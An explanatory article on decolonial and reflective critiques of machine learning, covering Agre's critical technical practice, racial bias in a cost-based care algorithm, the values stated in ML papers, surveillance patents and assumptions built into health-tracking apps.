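# Decolonial and reflective approaches to machine learning, and whether they change technical work

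## What the two approaches are and what they ask of developers

Decolonial and reflective approaches to machine learning are two related bodies of criticism and design practice. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Writers in both traditions hold that technical choices carry social values. In their view, when developers choose what a system should predict, which records it learns from, or which score counts as success, they also decide, often without noticing, whose interests count. These writers conclude that the people who build such systems should make criticism part of their technical work. The reflective tradition goes back to the American computer scientist Philip Agre and focuses on the unexamined assumptions of a technical field. Decolonial writers trace many of those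 assumptions, and the distribution of power around them, to European colonial rule.

Neither tradition asks developers to remove values from their work. In *Decolonial AI*, the paper that joined the two traditions, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) distinguish epistemic values, such as internal consistency, from contextual values, which reflect moral or social concerns. They report a strong consensus that contextual values have a legitimate role in choosing research projects and applying results. They object to values that nobody on the project has acknowledged or questioned.

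### The stages of a machine learning project

Suppose a health system wants to use years of records to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. The project begins with problem formulation, in which the team turns this aim into inputs, a target to predict and a measure of success. Hospital databases don't record need directly, so the team picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Next year's medical spending is a tempting choice because the billing office already records it.

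The team then gathers data, here the past records of many patients. These records contain little about people who rarely got to see a doctor. Each record needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to reproduce. In this case, the label comes from the bills. For other tasks, people label the data by hand, for example by sorting photographs or marking comments as abusive. Mohamed and colleagues describe much of that work as very badly paid, and in extreme cases prisoners do it.

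Next comes the training objective, the formula whose value the training procedure drives down as it adjusts the model. A common choice for predicting sums of money is the mean squared error:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here n is the number of patients, yᵢ is patient i's actual cost and ŷᵢ is the predicted cost. Squaring makes one error of $10,000 count as much as a hundred errors of $1,000. Because the errors are averaged, a group with two per cent of the patients has little effect on the result unless its errors are large. Squaring and averaging are decisions about which patients' errors matter, though developers often adopt them as a software default.

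To evaluate the model, the team runs it on records held back from training and computes a score. If the score compares predicted with actual spending, a model can score very well and still miss sick people on whom the health system spent little. In deployment, the last stage, someone decides where the system runs, how high a prediction must be for a patient to qualify, and what a patient can do about a refusal.

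The example is close to a real one. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for a care programme based on their health costs. The algorithm rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. Mohamed and colleagues trace the choice of cost as the target to the purchasers, large health systems that had put value for money ahead of reducing inequities when they chose vendors. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the problem formulation.

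The same kind of choice can arise in deployment. The British firm Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and in Kenya in 2017. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker data protection law there than in Britain. Decolonial writers also connect the choice of these countries to their history as British colonies.

### Colonialism, coloniality and reflexivity

Colonialism is the rule of one territory by a political power from another, as in British rule of Kenya until 1963. In *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, Ali (2016) uses the term to include the founding, exploitation and expansion of a colony, and the unequal relations between colonisers and colonised. He distinguishes it from colonisation, which refers mainly to settlement.

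Coloniality refers to patterns of power over labour, knowledge and authority that continue after colonial rule ends. English, for instance, remained a language of schooling and official business in independent Kenya. Decolonial work aims to find and undo such patterns. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o did decolonial work in this sense when he argued against English as the unassailable medium of teaching and discourse.

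The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano described coloniality as control over four dimensions of social life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity, meaning what counts as knowing and how people come to see themselves. Computing's role is most visible in the economic dimension. In *Postcolonial Computing*, Irani, Vertesi and colleagues (2010) point out that ever cheaper and faster computers depend on cheap labour and mineral extraction in Asia and Africa. Mohamed and colleagues use the term algorithmic coloniality for similar patterns in how organisations build, deploy and govern algorithms.

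People who call for decolonising a field can mean quite different things. Some want to remove the West from the centre of the subject. Others would keep existing knowledge and make room for different ways of producing it. A third group, in Mohamed and colleagues' account, wants scientists to start from the needs of marginalised people and ask who benefits from research and who goes unheard. A developer could immediately start asking who benefits from an ordinary project, but removing the West from the centre of computer science is presumably slow work for universities and funders.

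Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions, position and interests as part of the work. Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025), in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, applied it to three products, including Clue, an app that predicts menstrual cycles. They drew on their experience as both users and designers, looked for moments when a product failed to fit daily life, and traced those failures to assumptions built into the model. One assumption was that cycles are regular, which a developer with a regular cycle, or none, could easily have left in place.

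### From Agre to decolonial AI

Agre took his doctorate at MIT, where he worked in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) complained that AI had never had much reflexive practice. Insiders tended to answer criticism by saying that the critic had missed a basic point, or by asking for a system that performed better. He proposed a critical technical practice, in which criticism of a field's assumptions is part of building its systems. The practitioner would keep "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads the proposal as treating AI as mathematised philosophy, shaped by metaphors that have a history. On that reading, an engineer who adopts a standard method also adopts a philosophical position, knowingly or not.

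Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them, took up the idea. In the mid-2000s, a group at Cornell University that included Sengers and Boehner developed it into reflective design. Their paper *Reflective Design* defines reflection as bringing unconscious aspects of experience to awareness, so that people can make conscious choices about them. The group adopted Agre's method but tied it less closely to engineering. Agre had wanted designers to reflect when they could not solve a technical problem, while the Cornell group wanted both designers and users to reflect throughout design and use, to address social questions as well as to make technical progress.

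Irani and colleagues brought colonial history into the discussion of design in 2010. They wrote about technology for developing countries, but argued that all design, including design that is taken to be general, is located in a particular culture and involves power. Their approach, which they call postcolonial computing, therefore applies to Sweden as much as to India and is not a special method for "other" cultures.

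Ali thinks postcolonial computing does not go far enough because it focuses on culture and power but leaves out race and reparations. He proposes a decolonial computing that begins from the experience of people whom colonial powers excluded from producing knowledge. He also argues that computing is thoroughly colonial, because it is modern and there is no modernity without colonialism. That argument applies equally to every modern technology, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide which of two designs is worse.

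Mohamed, Png and Isaac combined the two approaches in 2020. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, so the argument came partly from inside the industry it criticised. Their three tactics were Agre's critical technical practice, learning from the people technology affects, and renewing political communities. Zhu and colleagues have since continued this line of work with health apps, and *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (Mitra, 2026) makes a related case for information retrieval, the research field behind search engines and recommendation systems.

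### What developers should do differently

Ali sets two minimum requirements. Practitioners should consider who they are and where they stand, geographically and politically, when they design, build or theorise. They should also try to build systems with and for people at the periphery, meaning places that receive a technology but have little say over it. For Ali, this includes being guided by the knowledge of those places and aiming to reduce the imbalance of power between them and the centre.

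Sengers and colleagues ask designers to make a habit of looking for the values built into the way their field frames problems, and for their own preconceptions. They also want designers to leave users room to doubt a product and put it to other uses. In one of their projects, a minimal messaging tool for long-distance couples, the researchers used the study diary to invite participants to redesign the tool and criticise the research. One user accused the team of spreading computer dependency, which the researchers took as a good sign.

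Mohamed and colleagues want developers to ask critical questions throughout technical work, whereas impact assessment is often a secondary task. A team can ask whose interests a target serves and still disagree about the answer, and none of these writers says when the team has reflected enough or which target it should then choose. Mohamed and colleagues openly accept that their tactics do not lead to a conclusive solution or method. That is a reasonable position for a critical theory, but it leaves open the practical question of what a team does after reflecting.

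### Four levels of outcome

A method of this kind can have an effect in four places.

| Level | What changes | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | What developers notice | Interviews, surveys, written reflections |
| Research plan | What they decide to do | A different target, dataset, partner or budget, or a cancelled project |
| Finished system | What the product does | A comparison of its behaviour before and after |
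| Effects on people | What happens in lives | Who receives care, money or scrutiny, against a suitable comparison |

Evidence at one level does not establish the next, because each level involves different people and constraints. Irani and colleagues describe a clear example from outside machine learning. A health charity had commissioned an Indian design firm to place prototype water filters in poor families' homes to address water-borne illness. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres between villages and heard few complaints about such illness, but many about health problems from excess fluoride in wells, which the filters would not remove. The charity chose not to pursue fluoride because cheap technology for filtering out bacteria already existed, whereas a fluoride filter would have required a longer research cycle for a problem that seemed less universal. The team relaxed its picture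 of the ideal participant and continued the study. A survey of the designers would have found that they were well aware of the fluoride problem, but their awareness did not change the plan.

A changed plan can also fail to produce a different system. Agre warned from experience that new intuitions are hard to turn into new technical methods, and that any new method must work alongside existing ones, which can pull it back towards the old assumptions. He and his colleague David Chapman had built a game-playing program as an alternative to conventional AI planning, but he later concluded that it repeated some of the confusions they had meant to escape.

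Sengers and colleagues wanted art museum visitors to be more than recipients of expert information, so they let them leave comments through the handheld tour guides. The feature worked, but visitors made limited and reserved use of it. When asked why, many gave answers like "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." Being able to comment had not changed visitors' sense of their own standing. The designers then built on something visitors already did, choosing what to look at, and let each person leave a digital mark on the works they had selected.

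The gap between research and use is even wider for commercial systems, because the researchers who devise a better method seldom control the product. Mitra, who worked for several years on fairness in search rankings, writes that it is unclear how much of the field's fairness research since 2018 has benefited society, and that researchers have no power to make companies deploy what they invent. This is an insider's judgement unsupported by measurement, but it points to deployment, a step that a count of published methods would miss.

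The levels need not occur in order. Mitra includes refusal among researchers' options. A team that declines to build a harmful system has changed its plan, and perhaps some people's lives, but there is no product to inspect. A better outcome also does not prove that reflection caused it, since a new law or purchaser could have changed the same target.

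## How social values enter technical choices

### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured racial bias in the American care-programme algorithm, which predicted patients' future medical costs to find the sickest. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. A model trained on those records therefore scored Black patients too low.

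Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health histories. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. More of the money spent on Black patients went on care such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or hypertension, so equal spending did not mean equal need.

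The model did its assigned job well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper about a tool for finding such faults, notes that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. In symbols, with E for an average and s for any given score:

E[cost | score = s, Black] ≈ E[cost | score = s, white]

E[illness | score = s, Black] > E[illness | score = s, white]

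A developer who has to predict cost will check the first line, but nobody can see the second line until someone collects a separate measure of illness.

A hypothetical example shows why better prediction would not help. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $800 on Black patients, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $4,800. Even if the model never makes an error, a Black patient needs six conditions to qualify, while a white patient needs five.

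The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. According to NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy.

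Chicago Booth, where one of the researchers works, reports that the team took its findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version with a different target, a combination of cost and active chronic conditions. It cut one measure of the bias, the extra illness among Black patients at a given score, by more than 80 per cent. This is good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the gap. The reduction was in the system's output, so it does not show whether patients' care changed.

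*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national check makes it unlikely that the finding is specific to that centre, but it covers the same algorithm.

Researchers have offered two explanations for why the product predicted cost. The health-literacy paper suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost-based proxy, while Mohamed and colleagues pointed to purchasers who wanted value for money. If the data scientists overlooked the problem, a habit of asking what the bills leave out might have led them to another target. If the purchasers insisted on cost, a developer could have seen the problem and still been overruled. The measurements cover scores and illnesses, not what anyone at the company knew,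 so they can't show which explanation is right.

### Epistemic and contextual values

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five epistemic values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The care algorithm did well on accuracy. Contextual values, in this case equity and low cost, entered earlier, in the choice of what it should predict.

The traditional ideal of value-free science allows contextual values at the start and end of research but not in between, when scientists weigh the evidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued against that ideal in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000).

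Douglas starts from the fact that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist may be wrong to accept it or wrong to reject it. The two mistakes hurt different people. If a chemical is wrongly called toxic, its makers lose money, whereas wrongly calling it safe harms other people's health. How much evidence is enough therefore depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement.

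Such judgements also arise long before the final conclusion. In research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Any policy for classifying borderline slides makes either false positives or false negatives more likely, and the other less likely. However, Douglas holds that values cannot replace evidence, and that wanting a chemical to be safe is never a reason to believe it is.

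Machine learning developers face the same problem whenever a model's output leads to a yes or a no. Let p be the probability that a patient needs help, a the harm of wasting a place on someone who doesn't need it, and b the harm of missing someone who does. The rule that minimises expected harm is to enrol the patient when

p ≥ a / (a + b)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as the other error, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The training data can help estimate p, but somebody has to decide how a compares with b.

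The strongest reply, which Richard Jeffrey made in 1956 against an earlier version of the argument, is that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One objection is that someone must classify the borderline slides before there is any probability to report. Gregor Betz answered in 2013 that scientists can hedge by giving a range, or by stating what follows under each assumption, until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt. Hedging often makes the finding vaguer.

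This reply works fairly well for thresholds. A developer can hand over a score and let the hospital choose the cut-off. But no cut-off would have fixed the care algorithm, because its scores reflected cost at every level. Hedging would have helped only if the vendor had called the score a forecast of spending and claimed nothing about need. Even then, buyers would have had to decide whether spending was what they cared about.

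That decision is about which question to ask, and even defenders of value-free science allow contextual values to influence that choice. The claim that a prediction target carries social values therefore doesn't depend on Douglas's argument. Her argument matters more for later choices, such as how to label doubtful cases and which errors to tolerate.

### What machine learning papers give as their reasons

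The care algorithm is a single product, whereas *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the values of the research field. The study covered 100 of the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Six researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, marking every property presented as desirable in machine learning research. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice if these were missing, and added other values as they found them. After merging similar values, they had 59.

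| What the 100 papers contained | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance as a value | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a social need | 32% |
| A rigorous case that the work serves that need | 4% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |

Of the papers, 32 per cent named a need, but only 4 per cent fully justified the connection to it. The rest of the 32 per cent gave a partial justification or none. The study's own summary gives a figure of 15 per cent, which includes only papers with at least some justification. None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Two mentioned harm, and only one of those discussed it. The papers that didn't mention harm included some on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

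Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Pairs of annotators independently read 40 per cent of the papers, and the team measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for discussion of harm, 0.60 for social need and only 0.45 for the values in each paper. The finding that almost no papers discuss harm doesn't depend on how the values are grouped, but the total of 59 does. Birhane (2021) counted 67 in an earlier version of the analysis, which appears in the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity*.

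Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose an unrepresentative sample because they wanted papers that other researchers admire and imitate. They leave generalising to later work. All the papers in the sample predate 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to write about broader impacts.

The closest thing to a repeat of the earlier study covers many more papers in much less depth. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) analysed 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022 in 32 subfields. They defined ten values, annotated 1,032 sentences by hand and used word lists to detect the values in the rest. Computer vision abstracts emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, much as the earlier study would suggest. In AI-related subfields as a group, discussion of seven of the ten values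 increased over the decade. *Research Borderlands* (2025) has since used the same ten values to compare how research communities frame their papers.

Jiang and colleagues included societal implications among their ten values but do not report what share of papers name a social need or a harm, so they did not test the two most striking results of the earlier study. They also warn against drawing conclusions about full papers from abstracts. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic detection and found that it did poorly on most values because authors often express them indirectly. Jiang and colleagues' word lists did better on their own test sentences, though with fewer and broader categories.

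### Computer vision and surveillance patents

A paper may have an application even if it doesn't name one. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced computer vision research into patents; *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

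They first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. Ninety per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. Nature Asia's 2025 press release gives the same figures for the published version. Most dealt with human bodies or body parts. Only one paper and one patent were solely about something non-human, and the rest referred to "images" or "objects" without specifying whether these included people.

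For the full collection, a patent counted as a surveillance patent if its text contained any of 57 listed words and phrases, and a paper counted as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. By this measure, the share of papers cited by patents that were used in surveillance rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s. The number of papers used in surveillance grew more than fivefold.

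The word list is the weakest part of the study. It includes "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "purchase". Applied literally, the rule would count any patent containing the phrase "on the other hand". The researchers inspected ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but ten patents is a small sample for a word as common as "hand".

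Counting a paper if even one surveillance patent cites it also raises the percentage. The study found about 11,000 surveillance patents, roughly half the total. If each citing patent independently has a 50 per cent chance of involving surveillance, a paper cited by three patents has an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) of being counted. The 79 per cent therefore doesn't measure the share of uses that involve surveillance. This counting rule doesn't explain the rise over time, since papers from the 1990s have had longer to collect citations.

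Kalluri and colleagues think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because many documents don't mention people. They define surveillance very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. This definition covers both a police camera and a car that detects pedestrians in order to brake. A patent records what its owner wants to protect, but it may not have led to a product, and it may cite a paper only as background.

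A narrower definition gives a very different number. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) counted papers that worked on any of six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and tracking a person across cameras. These papers made up 5.5 per cent of about 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and the share stayed fairly stable. They left out general-purpose tasks such as removing noise from images, which is useful for wedding photos as well as surveillance footage, and they call their count conservative.

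The two results are compatible because surveillance is the goal of few papers, while many supply methods that a surveillance product can use. In Trinity College Dublin's account of the *Nature* study, Birhane suggests that researchers could refuse or cancel surveillance projects. A team working on crowd counting could do that, but a team that improves object detection in general has no surveillance project to cancel and can't control who uses the result.

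### What a paper's silence shows

Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define the field's leading values in ways that concentrate power. Their best example is efficiency, which could mean that a poor university can afford to run a model. But only 15 per cent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources, and most of the discussion was about scaling up. Over the same decade, the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45 to 79 per cent.

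A paper's silence about social aims adds little evidence to this case. Conference papers are short and reviewers reward technical results, so an author may think hard about harm and write nothing about it. Explicit statements about social impact also show little. The NeurIPS checklist now asks authors about social impact, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) answers the same question in one sentence, saying that its authors believe there is no direct impact. *Value Entanglement* (2026) mentions a benefit for aligning AI with human values and rules out harm from malicious or unfair use, but neither answer identifies whose interests the method serves.

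The care algorithm also shows that a system with a social purpose can treat people unfairly. It served an obvious social need, yet it passed over sick Black patients. A paper describing it could have scored well on the social-need scale, above a paper on faster matrix arithmetic that disadvantaged nobody. Counting papers that state a social purpose therefore cannot replace testing whether the systems they describe treat people fairly.

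Evidence that a method favours some people has to come from the method or its results. Birhane and colleagues come closer to such evidence when they observe that the papers measure performance by averaging over individual predictions, with equal weight for each. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time for most people but 60 per cent of the time for a group that makes up a twentieth of the data, its overall accuracy is still 93.25 per cent. A paper that reports only the average could hide such a gap, but finding out whether one exists requires testing each group separately, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

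The argument about power also needs outside evidence about who runs the methods, who can't afford to, and what each group gains. Growing corporate ties fit the argument, but another possible explanation is that firms hired people who were already writing influential papers. Birhane and colleagues say only that the ties are consistent with values that centralise power, and they cite other writers for the causal claim.

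The text analyses show, at least for influential papers, which reasons authors expect their peers to accept. This is decent evidence of what the field rewards but weaker evidence of what researchers notice, since people don't write down everything they notice. Learning what a method does requires looking beyond the prose. Kalluri and colleagues found a paper on classifying objects that never mentioned humans in its text, but its first figure, in three-point type, listed "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the objects.

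## Critical technical practice: questioning assumptions while building

Researchers who analyze published papers can find assumptions only after the work is finished. Agre wanted the people who build systems to notice their assumptions while they could still change the program. His method grew out of his frustration as a student at MIT, where he spent his first years looking for an original thesis topic and kept arriving at solutions that others had already published. When he studied how a program might learn concepts, every attempt led back to the same mathematical structure, a lattice of possible definitions. He later decided that the idea was inescapable only for someone who shared the field's assumptions about concepts and evidence, which he could not see as optional at the time.

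### The planning theory Agre opposed

Agre ended up attacking an assumption about planning that came from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. In their theory, behaviour is orderly because people carry out a mental plan with the same order. These plans have levels. A morning might consist of dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each made up of smaller actions, down to some basic repertoire.

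AI researchers turned this into software. A planning program took a goal, worked out a sequence of basic actions to reach it, stored the sequence, and then executed it much as a computer runs a program.

Agre thought that the word "plan" protected the theory from criticism because it had both a technical sense, a particular data structure, and an everyday sense that covered any purposeful behaviour. To AI researchers, a critic who denied that people carry such data structures in their heads therefore seemed to deny that behaviour had any order at all. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, makes a related point about program code. A programmer can name a function "reason" or "think", and the name may matter a great deal in the resulting research paper, but it has no effect on what the compiled program does.

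### From a notebook to a program

Agre began by filling a notebook with detailed stories from his own day, at first to collect real examples of planning. AI researchers had long drawn ideas from introspection, trying to observe their own thinking. Agre instead recorded events, such as washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish.

Next he named whatever recurred, a step he called "intermediation" because the names had to be neither very concrete nor very abstract. One of them was "hassle", a small trouble that keeps coming back in a routine, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit during the washing-up. Once he had written out one hassle in full, he started noticing similar ones elsewhere, and the details raised questions he hadn't been looking for. He kept this up for a couple of years.

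The stories led him further from the concepts he had learned. He came to believe that AI should start from routine interaction with a familiar world rather than problem-solving inside the head. On this view, someone washing dishes mostly responds to what is in the sink.

He then needed a vocabulary that his own field lacked. Two critics of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, led him to Martin Heidegger's philosophy of everyday life and Harold Garfinkel's sociology. At first he tried to read these books as specifications for a mechanism and found them impenetrable. The French historian of ideas Michel Foucault gave him something closer to a procedure, which was to ask what two opposing schools have in common and how that common ground arose. Psychology's main dispute had been between behaviourism, which avoided talk of mental processes, and the cognitive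 approach that AI had adopted. Treating the two as parts of one historical formation let him see his own training as one starting point among others.

An AI dissertation required a working program, so the last step was to build one based on the new idea. His program RA operated in a "blocks world", a standard test setting in which software rearranges simulated blocks. RA improvised, reasoning through its situation afresh as fast as it could, whereas a conventional planner would have worked out the whole sequence of moves first. If a block turned up somewhere unexpected, an improvising program could base its next decision on the new position, while a stored plan might already be out of date.

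The second program, Pengi, was mainly the work of his fellow student David Chapman, and Agre joined towards the end. Pengi controlled a cartoon penguin in a video game. It improvised in the same way as the first but had a more realistic model of vision.

Agre later criticized both programs. In each, the simulated agent saw its world from above, as if the agent, except for one hand or one penguin, were infinitely far from the action. In RA's world each block was labeled with its name, so the program never had to work out which block was which. This treated the program's internal symbols as part of the world, one of the confusions Agre had set out to escape. Pengi didn't automatically have access to everything on the screen, but it had no body or real location either. Anything visible might matter at any moment, and the program could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen.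 Agre did not consider the programs failures and thought their methods might have lasting value, but he conceded to his critics that in technical terms the programs were incremental advances.

The paper on Pengi attracted many citations. Agre attributes this partly to the American military's growing interest in autonomous battlefield robots, since programs that coped with changing surroundings suited that strategy. Rodney Brooks and others were also working on broadly similar problems, with less elaborate philosophy. The new style became established in AI, but researchers could evidently arrive at it without Agre's habit of recording everyday hassles in a notebook.

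Masis admires Agre's attention to metaphors but argues that human existence is open-ended in a way no program can capture, so Agre's attempt to implement Heidegger's account of everyday practice was bound to fall short. This is a serious objection to building a faithful model of human activity, but less so to the habit of questioning assumptions, which a team can practise on a much smaller problem, such as what a period tracker should predict.

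### Must a critic build something better?

When Agre explained his ideas to colleagues, they told him to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's, and then everybody would believe him. He gives three reasons why this demand is wrong.

Researchers need room to reflect on their field's methods, and many good criticisms will go unpublished if every paper has to end with a new working system. For example, the discovery that a care-management algorithm passed over sick Black patients would have been worth publishing even if the manufacturer had never tried a second version.

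Agre's next reason is that AI lies between science and engineering. A scientific theory can be attacked for weak evidence or bad reasoning, but the only legitimate complaint about an engineering method is that it isn't useful. Agre observed that AI researchers made claims about knowledge or learning but, when pressed, replied that their systems showed knowledge in general, not human knowledge in particular. They then went back to comparing the systems with people. This argument works against anyone who makes claims about the human mind, but it is little help against a vendor who says only that its model predicts hospital readmissions more accurately. A more accurate model would be a fair reply to that vendor, but a philosophical critique based on Heidegger would not.

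However, performance can't settle a dispute about what to predict. The critics of the care algorithm had to use a different measure, illness, to show what was wrong with it. So it is reasonable to ask critics for a result, but not to insist that they use the existing score.

The remaining reason is about language. If people can describe any program as "planning", they will tell a critic who builds an alternative that it is nothing new. Critics can answer, in ordinary technical terms, that a theory that fits every possible program makes no predictions.

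Agre's own test asks critics to work out what trouble a mistaken assumption should cause in practice, then look for that trouble in the technical work. If they find it, research can continue from a deeper understanding of it. If they don't, he suggests asking why people have overlooked it. Sometimes that is the right question, since an average score can hide failures in a small group, but a critic who always asks it can never be shown to be wrong. The test would be better if critics also had to say in advance which results would count against them.

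### Three well-being products

In the planning research of the 1980s, programmers wrote their assumptions into code as symbols and rules. Machine learning developers write fewer rules, but they still choose categories, measurements and outputs. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, condense Agre's method into steps that suit this work. A team identifies the core metaphors and assumptions of its field, notices what they push to the margins, moves that to the centre, and develops technology around it. This version is easier to teach than two years of notebooks, but it leaves out how to find the assumptions, which Agre listed first among the difficulties.

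Zhu and colleagues examined three products. They found assumptions through the products' failures in daily life, or through technical decisions that didn't fit the results. They then used agential realism, physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's theory that measuring something helps create the phenomenon measured, to imagine other models.

| Product | Assumption they found | Alternative | Status |
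|---|---|---|---|
| Clue, a period tracker | Cycles are regular, and users are cisgender women | Help users explore what makes their own cycles vary | Speculative for Clue; two other apps, Drip and Self, explore some similar ideas |
| A social fitness app | A person's preferences stay the same when the app changes their surroundings | Model the person and the surroundings as two learners that influence each other | Speculative |
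| The Oura ring, a health tracker | People are either well or ill, and have stable routines | Model the transitions, and let users choose the time window | Speculative |

One member of the team had gone through the Clue app as a customer would, from registration to leaving. When users switch on the predictions, they see a notice that people with varying cycles might want to switch them off. The notice lists teenagers, people aged 45 or over, people who are breastfeeding or have recently been pregnant, and people with conditions such as endometriosis. Clue also recommends hiding irregular cycles from the data. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of 267,209 people in the United States in which 22 per cent had irregular cycles. The study left out teenagers, whose cycles vary more.

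Clue's developers clearly know this, since another notice, headed "Your body is not a clock", reassures users that variation is normal and healthy. As far as an outsider can tell, this knowledge led them to change the help text but not the model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that training on more irregular cycles would shift the averages but keep the idea of a regular cycle. They are right about models that output a single date. Suppose one user's last six cycles lasted 24, 38, 27, 35, 30 and 26 days, and another user's all lasted 30. Both average 30 days, so a predictor based on the average would give both the same cycle length. Giving the first user a two-week range would be more honest, and this change to the output requires no new philosophy. The proposed alternative is more ambitious. It would let users see how their cycles cluster and explore links with shift work, stress, hormones or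 illness. That might tell them why their cycles vary, but it wouldn't necessarily tell them when their next period will start, and preparing for bleeding is a main reason people use these apps.

The Oura case draws on a six-month diary kept by one wearer, a member of the research team. The ring's software calculates a daily "readiness" score out of 100 by comparing the past two weeks with a two-month trend. It has two modes, Normal and Rest. The wearer had recurring bouts of dizziness, tremors, chest pain and mild fever that lasted five to seven days, and during many of them the ring showed her health as normal. In June 2024 her readiness score was high, but the ring detected a change in her body temperature and suggested Rest mode. She used it for two days. Her score recovered after one day, and she returned to Normal mode while still feeling unwell. Travel caused a different mismatch, because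 her routines took time to settle after each move and the software had no category for that period.

A single diary is enough to show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often, and Zhu and colleagues say that their results don't generalise. They also didn't test whether a model of transitions would have served the wearer better. Such a model might have to distinguish the start of an illness from ordinary variation within a day or two, and could easily raise more false alarms.

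The fitness app differs from the other two because Zhu helped create it. It was meant to find out whether a user walks more after seeing more active or less active people, and then to show that user more of the motivating kind. Looking back at the project, Zhu and colleagues noticed that the software learns this preference while the user sees a mixture of people, and then changes the mixture. Someone who liked comparing themselves with a few slower walkers may feel differently once nearly everyone is slower, and the model has no data on that situation.

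The developers had also chosen among algorithms by trying them on simulated users, whose daily steps imitated the statistics of real Fitbit data, because they couldn't run a separate human study for every candidate. Zhu and colleagues think this encouraged the developers to treat people as passive recipients, but they don't offer an alternative that takes less work than human studies.

### How a bandit algorithm neglects people

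The same project did produce one alternative that people used. It concerned the app's bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options without knowing in advance how well each will work. The algorithm sometimes tries different options to learn about them, and otherwise picks the one with the best expected result.

In the fitness project, two people shared a team with an artificial player, and the options were different daily step counts for that player. The researchers did not tell the participants that one teammate was artificial. Suppose a high count makes Ana walk 900 more steps and Ben 400 fewer, while a low count makes Ben walk 300 more and Ana 100 fewer. The high count adds 500 steps in total, and the low count adds 200. An algorithm that maximises the total will choose the high count every day, even though it discourages Ben. This can happen without anyone intending it, because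 the algorithm adds the two people's steps together.

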